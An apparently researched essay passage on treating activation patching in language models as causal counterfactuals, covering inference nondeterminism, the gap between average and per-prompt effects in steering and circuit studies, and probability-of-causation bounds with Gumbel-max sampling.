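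Rerunning the model with a patch gives the exact probabilities that the model would have assigned to the next token, but it may not show which token the user would have received. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random, and the software rarely records the draws. To determine which token the user would have received, a researcher needs the original random draw or has to infer something about it from the token that appeared. Ravfogel and colleagues treat this sampling noise as the only source of randomness in text generation and model the text as a deterministic function of it.

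A patch can also test a claim about a concept, such as what the model would have output had it taken the landmark to be in Rome, but only if the overwritten numbers encode that concept and not much else. Geiger and colleagues similarly say that knowing every low-level fact is not enough to understand the principles behind a model's behaviour.

I suspect that much of the dispute comes from this difference in subject.

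Joshi and colleagues come from causal representation learning, which tries to recover human-interpretable variables from data. They write that a counterfactual needs a model of how "latent variables" interact. That requirement makes sense for human-interpretable variables, because nobody has the equations that connect them. But a language model's weights specify the equations that connect its activations, so anyone who has the model has those equations.

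Finally, a forward pass doesn't include the process that produced the prompt. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply. Suppose patching the forward passes that produced the first reply would have turned it from a harmful answer into a refusal. A rerun can establish that, but not whether the user would then have given up or tried another jailbreak, because the researcher can't rerun the user from the same state of mind. The same problem arises when a model browses the web or runs code, unless the researcher can restore the websites and the computing environment to their earlier state.

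Pearl's action step sets a variable without changing its causes, so a patch does not show what would have led the activation to be different. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also treats a simple network as a deterministic causal model with the input as its exogenous variable, but it carries out Pearl's three steps by changing the input and propagating it through the unchanged network. The aim is to study how neurons influence one another within the network's operational constraints. A patch on the Eiffel Tower prompt shows what would have happened had layer 5 changed while the prompt stayed the same, whereas changing the input shows what happens when the prompt changes and layer 5 changes with it. Both questions are legitimate, and a researcher should state which one an experiment addresses.

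Joshi and colleagues themselves leave room for patching to count. They list three open questions for the field:

1. When does activation patching coincide with counterfactual conditioning in transformers?
2. Where it does not, what is the least one must specify about the exogenous variables to restore a counterfactual meaning? Their example of a difficult case is coupling through the residual stream.
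3. Can researchers construct tasks on which interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ?

The determinism argument partly explains when the counterfactual and interventional answers coincide. They always do for claims about activations in a single forward pass on a known prompt, with logits or the top token as the outcome. The two-bit network is an example of the proposed kind of task, in which the two answers differ, provided that "interventional" means an average over prompts. If it means the response to a patch on one fixed prompt, no such task can exist in a deterministic network, because both answers are $g(h', x_0)$.

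Patching one attention head is a harder case because it also changes what later components read from the residual stream, and some of them may compensate. The rerun shows definitively what the model would have output with those components free to respond. A researcher who wants to know the head's contribution with later components frozen is asking about a different intervention and has to specify it. The difficulty is in stating the claim precisely and doesn't involve a hidden variable.

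### Reproducing the factual run

This reasoning depends on the network being deterministic in practice as well as in theory. If the unpatched network can give different outputs for the same prompt, a changed output after a patch is only weak evidence that the patch caused the change.

Commercial services return different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, is set to zero so that it always takes the most probable one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause to the way computers add numbers.

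Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, is rounded to fit. The order of addition therefore affects the result. In ordinary Python, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

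According to Thinking Machines, the order of addition in a language model's typical forward pass does not depend on which of the graphics processor's cores finishes first. When they multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result matched the original to the last bit. They reject the explanation many engineers give for why identical runs differ, which is that cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions happen in an unpredictable order too.

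The order of the additions can depend on other users' requests. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the number of requests can affect how the software divides up each sum. In a large batch, one core can add up all the terms for one request, but in a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. Thinking Machines showed this effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The difference looks large partly because each entry in the result was a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million.

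A server that receives the same set of requests will produce exactly the same outputs, but a user sees only their own request and can't control the others. In causal terms, the batch is an unrecorded exogenous variable, so there is again something to infer by abduction.

Rounding differences are usually too small to change which token the model picks, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the logits can put the other one ahead. The model then continues from a different text, and the replies can drift far apart. Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports in its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All the outputs matched when the software kept the order of addition the same for every batch size.

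That software is slower. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, mentions a task that went from 26 seconds to 42, while Morph puts the overhead at about 34%. A researcher who needs a few hundred patched runs of one prompt can easily tolerate either slowdown.

Higher numerical precision helps too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports controlled experiments on when outputs diverge across hardware, software and precision settings. It finds that evaluations often neglect precision, and presents a system that stores the weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in 32. This reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them, so the output could still change when two tokens are very nearly tied.

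Patching experiments are especially prone to the batching problem. A researcher might record the factual run by itself and then, to save time, run 64 patched versions together. The factual and patched runs would differ in batch size as well as in the patch. Using the same batch size for every run removes that difference. With some matrix routines, the result also depends on a request's position in the batch, so the position has to match too.

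Before interpreting any patched run, the researcher should rerun the prompt without a patch and confirm that it reproduces the original output. If the claim is about a token, the same token must appear, and comparing the logits will reveal smaller discrepancies. A mismatch could mean that the saved prompt lacks some hidden instructions, that the company has updated the model, or that batching has changed the arithmetic.

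The researcher should then patch the activation with itself, by overwriting the site with the value recorded there in the factual run. In Pearl's framework, setting a variable to the value it already had cannot change anything:

$$y_{h \leftarrow h_0}(x_0) = y_0$$

If the output changes anyway, the experiment contains an error. The code may have read the vector at one point in the layer and written it back at another, used the wrong token position, or lost precision when it saved the vector.

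Code that never writes the patch would pass both checks. To catch this error, the researcher can replace a layer's activations at every position with those from a source prompt of the same length. The output must then match the source prompt's output, because nothing from the original prompt reaches the later layers.

Sometimes the researcher cannot reproduce the original output, for instance because it came from a commercial service that has since changed its model. They can still study a new run of the same prompt, but any counterfactual claim then applies to that run and not to the reply the user received. If the unpatched output varies only slightly between runs, running the prompt 20 or 30 times without the patch gives the range of logit differences that rounding alone produces. Variation of a few thousandths cannot explain a change in the logit difference from −3.202 to 2, but it could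 explain a change from −0.001 to 0.001, so a patch followed by that smaller change may have had no effect.

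## Why an average effect does not settle what happens on one prompt

A researcher who can reproduce the factual run needs only one patched run to test a specific claim about that prompt. Most published patching results instead give the mean change over a set of prompts, and very different sets of individual results can have the same mean.

### Individual and average effects

Let $m(x)$ be the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer on prompt $x$, and let $m_{h \leftarrow h'}(x)$ be the same quantity in the patched run. The individual effect of the patch is

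$$\Delta(x) = m_{h \leftarrow h'}(x) - m(x)$$

and the average effect over $n$ prompts is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(x_i)$$

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, use the same pair of formulas but replace the logit difference with the probability of the correct answer. They take example-based prompts such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" and scramble the examples, giving "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". They then patch one attention head and record how much the probability of "Dirty" rises. To rank the heads, they average these changes over the prompts in each dataset and then over 21 datasets, which cover seven concepts in three formats. They also average the head's outputs on intact prompts to get the vector they patch in.

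Researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without the patch, so anyone who has calculated an average effect has already measured the effect on each prompt. The average does not show which prompts the patch affected, in which direction, or whether the effect on any prompt was large enough to change the model's answer.

Suppose ten prompts each have a logit difference of +2 in favour of the right answer. A patch lowers the difference by 3 on six of them, to −1, and raises it by 0.5 on the other four, to +2.5. The patch flips the answer on six of the ten prompts, even though the average effect is −1.6 and the mean patched logit difference, +0.4, still favours the right answer.

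Other sets of effects give the same two means:

| Individual effects on ten prompts starting at +2 | Average effect | Mean patched logit difference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten fall by 1.6 | −1.6 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Six fall by 3, four rise by 0.5 | −1.6 | +0.4 | 6 |
| Nine fall by 2.1, one rises by 2.9 | −1.6 | +0.4 | 9 |

Reporting a standard deviation with the mean helps less than one might expect. In the six-and-four case, the standard deviation is about 1.7. A reader who assumed a normal distribution with that spread around the mean of +0.4 would expect about 41% of answers to flip. The actual figure is 60%, and the estimate is wrong because the results form two clusters with nothing near the mean.

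A confidence interval around the mean can mislead too. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the 95% interval for the average effect would be roughly −1.7 to −1.5. This narrow interval describes uncertainty about the mean, not how much the effect varies between prompts. Patching would still flip the answer on 600 prompts and strengthen it on the other 400.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel, as in the switch and lamp example, so a researcher who ranks components by average effect may discard one that matters on every prompt.

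### What to report instead

The simplest remedy is to publish the individual effects, ideally as a table with one row per prompt and as a plot of the patched logit difference against the unpatched one. A reader can then look up the prompt they care about. Where space allows only a few numbers, the most useful is the share of answers that flip:

$$\text{share of flips} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,m(x_i) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ m_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_i) < 0\,\big]$$

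The sum counts the prompts on which the model's preference changes from the right answer to the wrong one. Changes from wrong to right need a separate count, or the two could cancel. The researcher should also report the share of prompts with a positive effect and the share with a negative one.

An average recovery percentage can hide how much the effect varies between prompts. "Patching this head restores 80% of the logit difference" might mean that every prompt recovers four fifths of the way, or that four fifths of prompts recover fully and the rest not at all. Someone investigating a single failure could expect partial recovery in the first case, but in the second they could not tell from the average whether patching the head would have any effect on their prompt.

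The share of prompts on which the patch flips the answer is itself an average, but it can help with individual cases. If an investigator has lost the prompt but knows what population it came from, a 60% share is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the patch would have changed the answer. If the investigator later finds the prompt, they should run the patch on it and use that result instead of the estimate.

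### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

How much this matters in practice depends on how far prompts really differ. Some of the clearest evidence comes from steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to an activation to encourage some behaviour. In the notation used here, steering is a patch with the replacement value

$$h' = h_0 + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

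Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a chat model's persona and behaviour. They built each vector by averaging, over many questions, the model's activation on the desired answer minus its activation on the undesired one. They then added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on new questions from the same dataset, and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. A positive slope means that adding more of the vector moves the model toward the desired answer.

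The slopes varied widely from question to question. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, so on those questions the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Where the median slope was low, the questions often fell into two clusters, like the six-and-four example. For each question with a negative slope, the average had the wrong sign, even if the answer did not flip.

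Part of the variation came from the format of the question. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labeled "A", others when it was labeled "B", and how well many of them worked depended on whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they built the vectors. Balancing stops a label from biasing the average, but the effect on any one question can still depend on the label. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

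*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) followed this up on 36 such datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the two models Tan and colleagues had used. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the activation differences that went into the average pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable where activations for the desired and undesired answers lay further apart along the steering vector. A researcher can check both properties before steering. The comparison is between datasets, so it helps identify behaviours for which steering is risky, but not the particular questions on which it will fail.

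Opiełka and colleagues found a related problem with vectors built from the heads with the largest average effects. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were almost at right angles. In one test with Llama-3.1-70B, they tried to make the model respond to "salty" with its opposite. The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. The ranking of heads was averaged over all the formats, so it did not show that the same heads carried such different content in each.

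### Circuits that match the model on average

Researchers also use averages to judge whether a circuit accounts for how a model does a task. They replace the activations outside the circuit and compare the result with the full model. A common score, called faithfulness, is

$$F = \frac{\bar{m}_C - \bar{m}_\emptyset}{\bar{m}_M - \bar{m}_\emptyset}$$

Here $\bar{m}_M$ is the full model's average logit difference, $\bar{m}_C$ is the circuit's, and $\bar{m}_\emptyset$ is the average for an empty circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model on average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders cautioned in 2024 that a high score of this kind does not imply a match on individual prompts.

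Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by testing whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. Their main test used indirect object identification, the task in the shopping sentences, where the model must name the person who receives something. GPT-2 Small scored the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 of the others.

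One circuit, which Wang and colleagues had identified by hand in 2023, has 26 attention heads. Replacing all other heads' outputs with averages gave a faithfulness of 0.956. The circuit gave the same name as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong, for an overall agreement of about 98.8%. A rule that always picked the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

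Three circuits found by automated searches reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors under the same conditions, even though the searches aimed to match the model's whole output distribution, not just its correct answers.

Errors may be harder to reproduce because they tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can change. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin. The hand-built circuit still matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. On some multiple-choice science questions, though, the gap disappeared under the same check. On a task about completing Python documentation, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%). So a circuit with a high average score can fail to reproduce the model's errors, though this doesn't always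 happen.

Zhang and colleagues then used 60,000 prompts to search for attention heads missing from the hand-built circuit that they could restore at particular token positions. They chose 63 additions. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts, which included 225 errors, the additions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors.

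Some of the restored heads carried information about the object being given. One prompt reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and GPT-2 Small wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the restored heads had taken from the object's position with the corresponding information from a prompt about a "snack". This produced the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. An explanation of one of these mistakes based on the original circuit would have left out the components that produced it.

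*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) also found that the object mattered. GPT-2 Small answered 79.7% of the 300 prompts correctly. It failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%) when the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of 255 (7.5%) for the other seven objects. These failure rates are much higher than Zhang and colleagues' because this study counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues only compared the two names. The results concern the unpatched model, but a patching study that mixed all eight objects would average over prompts on which the model behaves very differently even before any patch.

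### Several mechanisms within one task

Prompts can also differ in how the model reaches its answer. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each of many indirect-object prompts, which varied in the order of the names and used 15 wordings. Their method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards through the attention heads to find which earlier signals made each head attend where it did.

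In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped by wording instead. The shopping sentences belong in different groups under GPT-2 Small's split, because the answer is the second name, "Mary", when John gives the bag and the first name, "John", when Mary gives it.

GPT-2 Small used attention head 9.9, which copies the right name to the output, in both groups of prompts, but the head received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, the head relied on a signal that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about repetition and structure. Franco and colleagues treat these labels as suggestive only. They also traced only prompts that the model answered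 correctly. Their results give reason to expect the same patch to have different effects in the two groups, but they traced the circuits without patching and so did not measure the difference.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. Automated discovery methods usually score each connection between components on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the highest-scoring connections. Rai and colleagues first applied this procedure to a dataset that deliberately mixed addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what one of the boxes contains.

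In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms, which can't be seen from its high scores alone.

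They then made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. One entity-binding circuit in Qwen2.5-7B came from prompts that asked about the first object in a list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object.

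Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before averaging. They clustered prompts by which connections scored highly on each, then found a circuit for each cluster. The clusters largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The clusters are best treated as hypotheses to test, and each cluster's circuit still comes from an average over its prompts.

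### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits that look different can share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. Each prompt contained a sequence of unrelated words that started to repeat, and the model had to supply the next word. The rule was the same in every condition, but the words came from four bands of frequency in the training data, with a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran the extraction three times for each model and condition.

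Circuits contained different connections whether they came from different bands or the same one. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three extractions for a given band, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test prompts.

Connections that seemed specific to one condition also improved accuracy on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to every condition, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the connections came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the set common to all five lacked.

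They also swapped activations at the final position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

The results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who included a copying task among their four and found that all nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions. The failures in both directions came from indirect object identification and entity binding, where the variants changed the structure of the prompt and not just how common its words were. The copying results therefore show only that a difference in circuit diagrams is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, not that prompts in general share one.

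### Telling one mechanism from several

Comparing which connections two circuits share is not enough to tell whether they transfer. In Rai and colleagues' data, the typical overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, on a scale where 1 means identical. Before comparing circuits, a researcher should repeat the extraction on the same kind of prompt to see how much circuits vary by chance.

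A more informative test is to run each circuit on the other group's prompts. If both circuits work, the groups are more likely to share a mechanism, although each circuit might instead contain two mechanisms, as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding seems to. If only one works, the circuit that fails may just be smaller. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer words. They attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits from rarer words.

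A test of a circuit should keep only the connections in that circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, which lets extra information through. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Researchers can also remove the parts that appear specific to one group. If the groups use separate mechanisms, this should harm performance on that group much more than on the other. Swapping activations between the groups tests whether later components can use them interchangeably. A researcher who finds no difference also needs to know that the tests could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, confirmed that the rules used different components, and found that their procedure distinguished them.

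Researchers should also report the results of these tests for individual prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. Two circuits with similar overall accuracy can therefore give different answers to a particular prompt. These differences did not follow word frequency.

A patch can also work the same way on two prompts but change the output on only one of them. Suppose it lowers the logit difference by 3 on both. If the first prompt starts at +2, it ends at −1 and the output flips. If the second starts at +5, it ends at +2 and the output stays the same. To predict whether the patch will flip the output on a new prompt, a researcher needs to know that prompt's unpatched logit difference as well as the mechanism.

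### From one prompt to many

The reverse mistake is to treat a correct result on one prompt as a general finding. In the ten-prompt example, a researcher who tested only one of the four prompts where the patch strengthened the right answer would report that it does so in general. A researcher who tested only one of the other six would report that the patch destroys the right answer. Both would be correct about the prompt they tested, but the first would be wrong about six of the other nine prompts and the second about four.

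Generalising takes a sample of prompts from a stated population, such as all indirect-object sentences that a given template can produce. If a researcher draws $n$ prompts at random and the patch flips every one, then with 95% confidence the share of flips in the population is at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

For one prompt this is only 5%. For ten it is 74%, and for sixty it is 95%.

The calculation fails if the researcher chose the prompts because they were interesting. Harmful replies that people report are not a random sample of a model's conversations, and a patch that would have prevented one may do nothing, or do damage, on other prompts. A small random sample can also miss a group of prompts on which the patch has a different effect. "The keys" appeared in 15% of Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts, so about one in five random samples of ten would contain none of them.

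A random sample also does not support claims about prompts outside the population it was drawn from. When Tan and colleagues changed the instructions that came with their questions, steering vectors that had worked well usually still worked, but less well on average, and they failed for some behaviours. A researcher who wants to cover new wordings, languages or system instructions has to include them in the sample.

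A single prompt can still refute a universal claim. If someone says that a patch always flips the answer, one patched run that leaves the answer unchanged proves them wrong.

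## When the output was sampled at random

A patched rerun shows what the logits or the most probable token would have been on one prompt. When the software sampled a reply's tokens at random, an investigator also has to specify which tokens the same random draws would have produced under the patched probabilities.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.3, and a patch raises this to 0.6. In the conversation under investigation, the model complied. Would it have refused with the patch in place?

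Running the patched model will produce a refusal 60% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the user would have received one, because each run uses fresh random draws unrelated to the ones behind the user's reply. For example, suppose the investigator patches the activation with its own recorded value. Nothing in the model changes, so the user would have received exactly the same reply. A rerun with fresh draws would still refuse 30% of the time, so a patch that does nothing would seem to have a 30% chance of preventing the harm.

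### What the two probabilities imply

For any given outcome of the random draws, the model either refuses or complies without the patch, and either refuses or complies with it. Let $q$ be the probability that it complies without the patch and refuses with it. The known totals then determine the other three entries:

| | Refuses with the patch | Complies with the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses without the patch | $0.6 - q$ | $q - 0.3$ | 0.3 |
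| Complies without the patch | $q$ | $0.7 - q$ | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so $q$ must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Since the model complied, only the second row applies, and dividing by its total gives

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 43\% \ \le\ P(\text{refuses with the patch} \mid \text{complied without it}) \ \le\ \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 86\%$$

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general formula. If $r$ is the probability of refusal without the patch and $r'$ the probability with it, the bounds are

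$$\frac{\max(0,\ r' - r)}{1 - r} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\min(r',\ 1 - r)}{1 - r}$$

Tian and Pearl call the quantity between these bounds the probability of sufficiency. In epidemiology, it is the chance that a healthy, unexposed person would have fallen ill if exposed. The formula requires that nothing influences both the exposure and the outcome. This holds here because the software draws its random numbers independently of whether anyone has patched an activation. Tian and Pearl also prove that narrowing the bounds requires further assumptions.

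Each value in the range corresponds to a different way of using the random draw. Suppose the software draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and the model refuses whenever $u$ is below the refusal probability. Since the model complied, $u$ was at least 0.3. The patched model would have refused if $u$ was below 0.6, so the probability that it would have refused is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Under this rule, the patch never turns a refusal into compliance. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity and show that it reduces the range to a single value, the lower bound.

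If the patched model instead refused whenever $u$ was above 0.4, all its refusals would fall on draws that had led to compliance before, and the answer would be 86%. If the two models used independent draws, it would be 60%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that, more generally, knowing more about the causal structure can tighten the bounds by ruling out some joint distributions.

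The bounds are narrow when the patch has a large effect. If it raises the probability of refusal from 0.01 to 0.99, the chance that a compliant run would have refused is at least about 99%, whatever the sampler does. If it raises the probability only from 0.3 to 0.31, that chance could be anywhere from about 1% to 44%.

Similar bounds apply when the change was already in place. Suppose a steering vector raised the probability of a harmful reply from 0.1 to 0.3, and a harmful reply then occurred. The chance that it would not have occurred without the vector is at least (0.3 − 0.1)/0.3, or 67%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubled a risk. More than doubling the risk puts the lower bound above 50%, which meets the "more probable than not" standard.

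### When the record is a specific reply

The figures of 43% and 86% use only the fact that the model complied, whereas an investigator usually has the full text of the reply. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the bounds to outcomes with more than two values. If the observed outcome $i$ had probability $p_i$, and outcome $j$ has probability $p'_j$ with the patch, the reasoning behind the two-by-two table gives

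$$\frac{\max(0,\ p_i + p'_j - 1)}{p_i} \ \le\ P(j \text{ with the patch} \mid i \text{ without it}) \ \le\ \frac{\min(p_i,\ p'_j)}{p_i}$$

Any particular long reply is very unlikely. If its probability was one in a million, the lower bound on the chance that it would have been a refusal under the patch is zero unless the patched model refuses with probability above 0.999999. The upper bound is 100% unless the patched model refuses with probability below one in a million. The range from 43% to 86% therefore applies only to compliant replies as a group, and the chance for an individual reply could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

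The same formula gives a more useful result when $j$ is the observed reply $y_0$. The chance that the patched model would have produced exactly the same text is then at most $p'(y_0)/p(y_0)$. A researcher can compute both probabilities by running the recorded text through the model with and without the patch and multiplying the token probabilities in each run. If the patch makes the reply a tenth as probable, there is at least a 90% chance that the user would have received a different text, though that text might still have been harmful.

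### Three tokens and a choice of coupling

A coupling is a rule that determines which token the same random draw yields before and after the probabilities change. The shared threshold is an obvious choice when there are two outcomes, but with three or more, several equally ordinary rules can give completely different results.

Suppose the next token is A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the factual run produced B. A patch changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

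One common way to draw a token is inverse-CDF sampling, or inverse transform sampling. The software divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as the token's probability. It then draws a number $u$ and picks the token whose stretch contains it. With the tokens in the order A, B, C, B originally runs from 0.5 to 0.75. With the patch, A runs from 0 to 0.25, B from 0.25 to 0.5, and C from 0.5 to 1. Every draw that gave B now gives C, even though B's probability has not changed.

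In the order B, A, C, token B covers 0 to 0.25 both times, so the output would certainly have stayed B. The order doesn't affect how often the software picks each token, but here it reverses the counterfactual answer.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, encountered this problem while studying which patients might have fared differently under another treatment policy. One of their examples has four outcomes, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, which an intervention changes to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the second outcome occurred, inverse-CDF sampling in numerical order implies that the third would have occurred under the intervention. This is odd, because the intervention lowered the third outcome's probability and left the second's unchanged. Swapping the third and fourth outcomes in the order changes the implied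 outcome from the third to the fourth.

To exclude such results, Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ occurred, another outcome $j$ can replace it only if the intervention raises $j$'s probability by a larger factor:

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In the three-token example, the patch halves A's probability, leaves B's unchanged and doubles C's. If the original output was B, stability therefore allows the counterfactual output to be B or C, but not A.

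### The Gumbel-max rule

Oberst and Sontag showed that a well-known sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick, always satisfies this condition. It works as follows:

1. Compute the logit $z_t$ of every token in the vocabulary.
2. For each token, draw a separate random number $g_t$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, for example by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking $-\log(-\log u)$.
3. Add the two numbers for each token and pick the token with the highest total.

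Choosing the token with the highest total $z_t + g_t$ selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. This is because $e^{-(z_t + g_t)}$ behaves like the waiting time of an alarm clock that rings at random at an average rate of $e^{z_t}$. The highest total corresponds to the shortest wait, and the chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

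The counterfactual token is the one with the highest total when the original noise is added to the patched logits. In the three-token example, the log probabilities can serve as logits, which are −0.69 for A and −1.39 each for B and C. Suppose the noise is 0.1 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.7 for C. The totals are then −0.59, −0.19 and −0.69, so the model outputs B. The patch lowers A's logit by log 2 ≈ 0.69 and raises C's by the same amount, which brings C's total to 0.01 and changes the output to C. If C's noise had been 0.3, its patched total would have been −0.39, and the output would still have been B.

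B's overall chance of surviving follows from a short calculation. To win without the patch, B's noise has to exceed A's by at least log 2 and exceed C's by any amount. To win with the patch, it has to exceed C's by at least log 2 and A's by any amount. To win both times, it has to beat both by at least log 2. That is the same as winning a single contest in which A, B and C have weights 2, 1 and 2, and the probability of this is 1/5. B wins the unpatched contest with probability 1/4, so

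$$P(\text{B with the patch} \mid \text{B without it}) = \frac{1/5}{1/4} = 0.8$$

In the remaining 20% of cases, C replaces it. With only two outcomes, the Gumbel-max rule gives the same answer as the shared threshold, so it also gives 43% in the refusal example.

| Coupling, given that B occurred | Stays B | Becomes C | Becomes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-CDF, order A, B, C | 0% | 100% | 0% |
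| Inverse-CDF, order B, A, C | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent draws | 25% | 50% | 25% |

### Inferring the noise from the text

The Gumbel-max rule needs the noise from the factual run, which the software has rarely kept. Ravfogel and colleagues infer plausible values from the text itself, a procedure they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. This is the abduction step of Pearl's procedure. At each position in the recorded text, they take the original model's logits $z_s$ and proceed as follows:

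1. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_s e^{z_s}$. The highest total has this distribution whichever token wins.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, and cut off at the winner's total so that no other token can overtake it.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. The remainder is the noise.

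They then generate text from the altered model, adding the inferred noise to the new logits at each position and picking the token with the highest total. If the new text is longer than the original, they draw fresh noise for the extra positions. The original model with the inferred noise reproduces the recorded text exactly, so any difference between the two texts comes from the intervention.

Many noise values fit the same record, and one pass gives only one text that might have appeared, so a researcher has to repeat the procedure to estimate how probable each counterfactual is. In the three-token example, about 80 of 100 repetitions would keep B.

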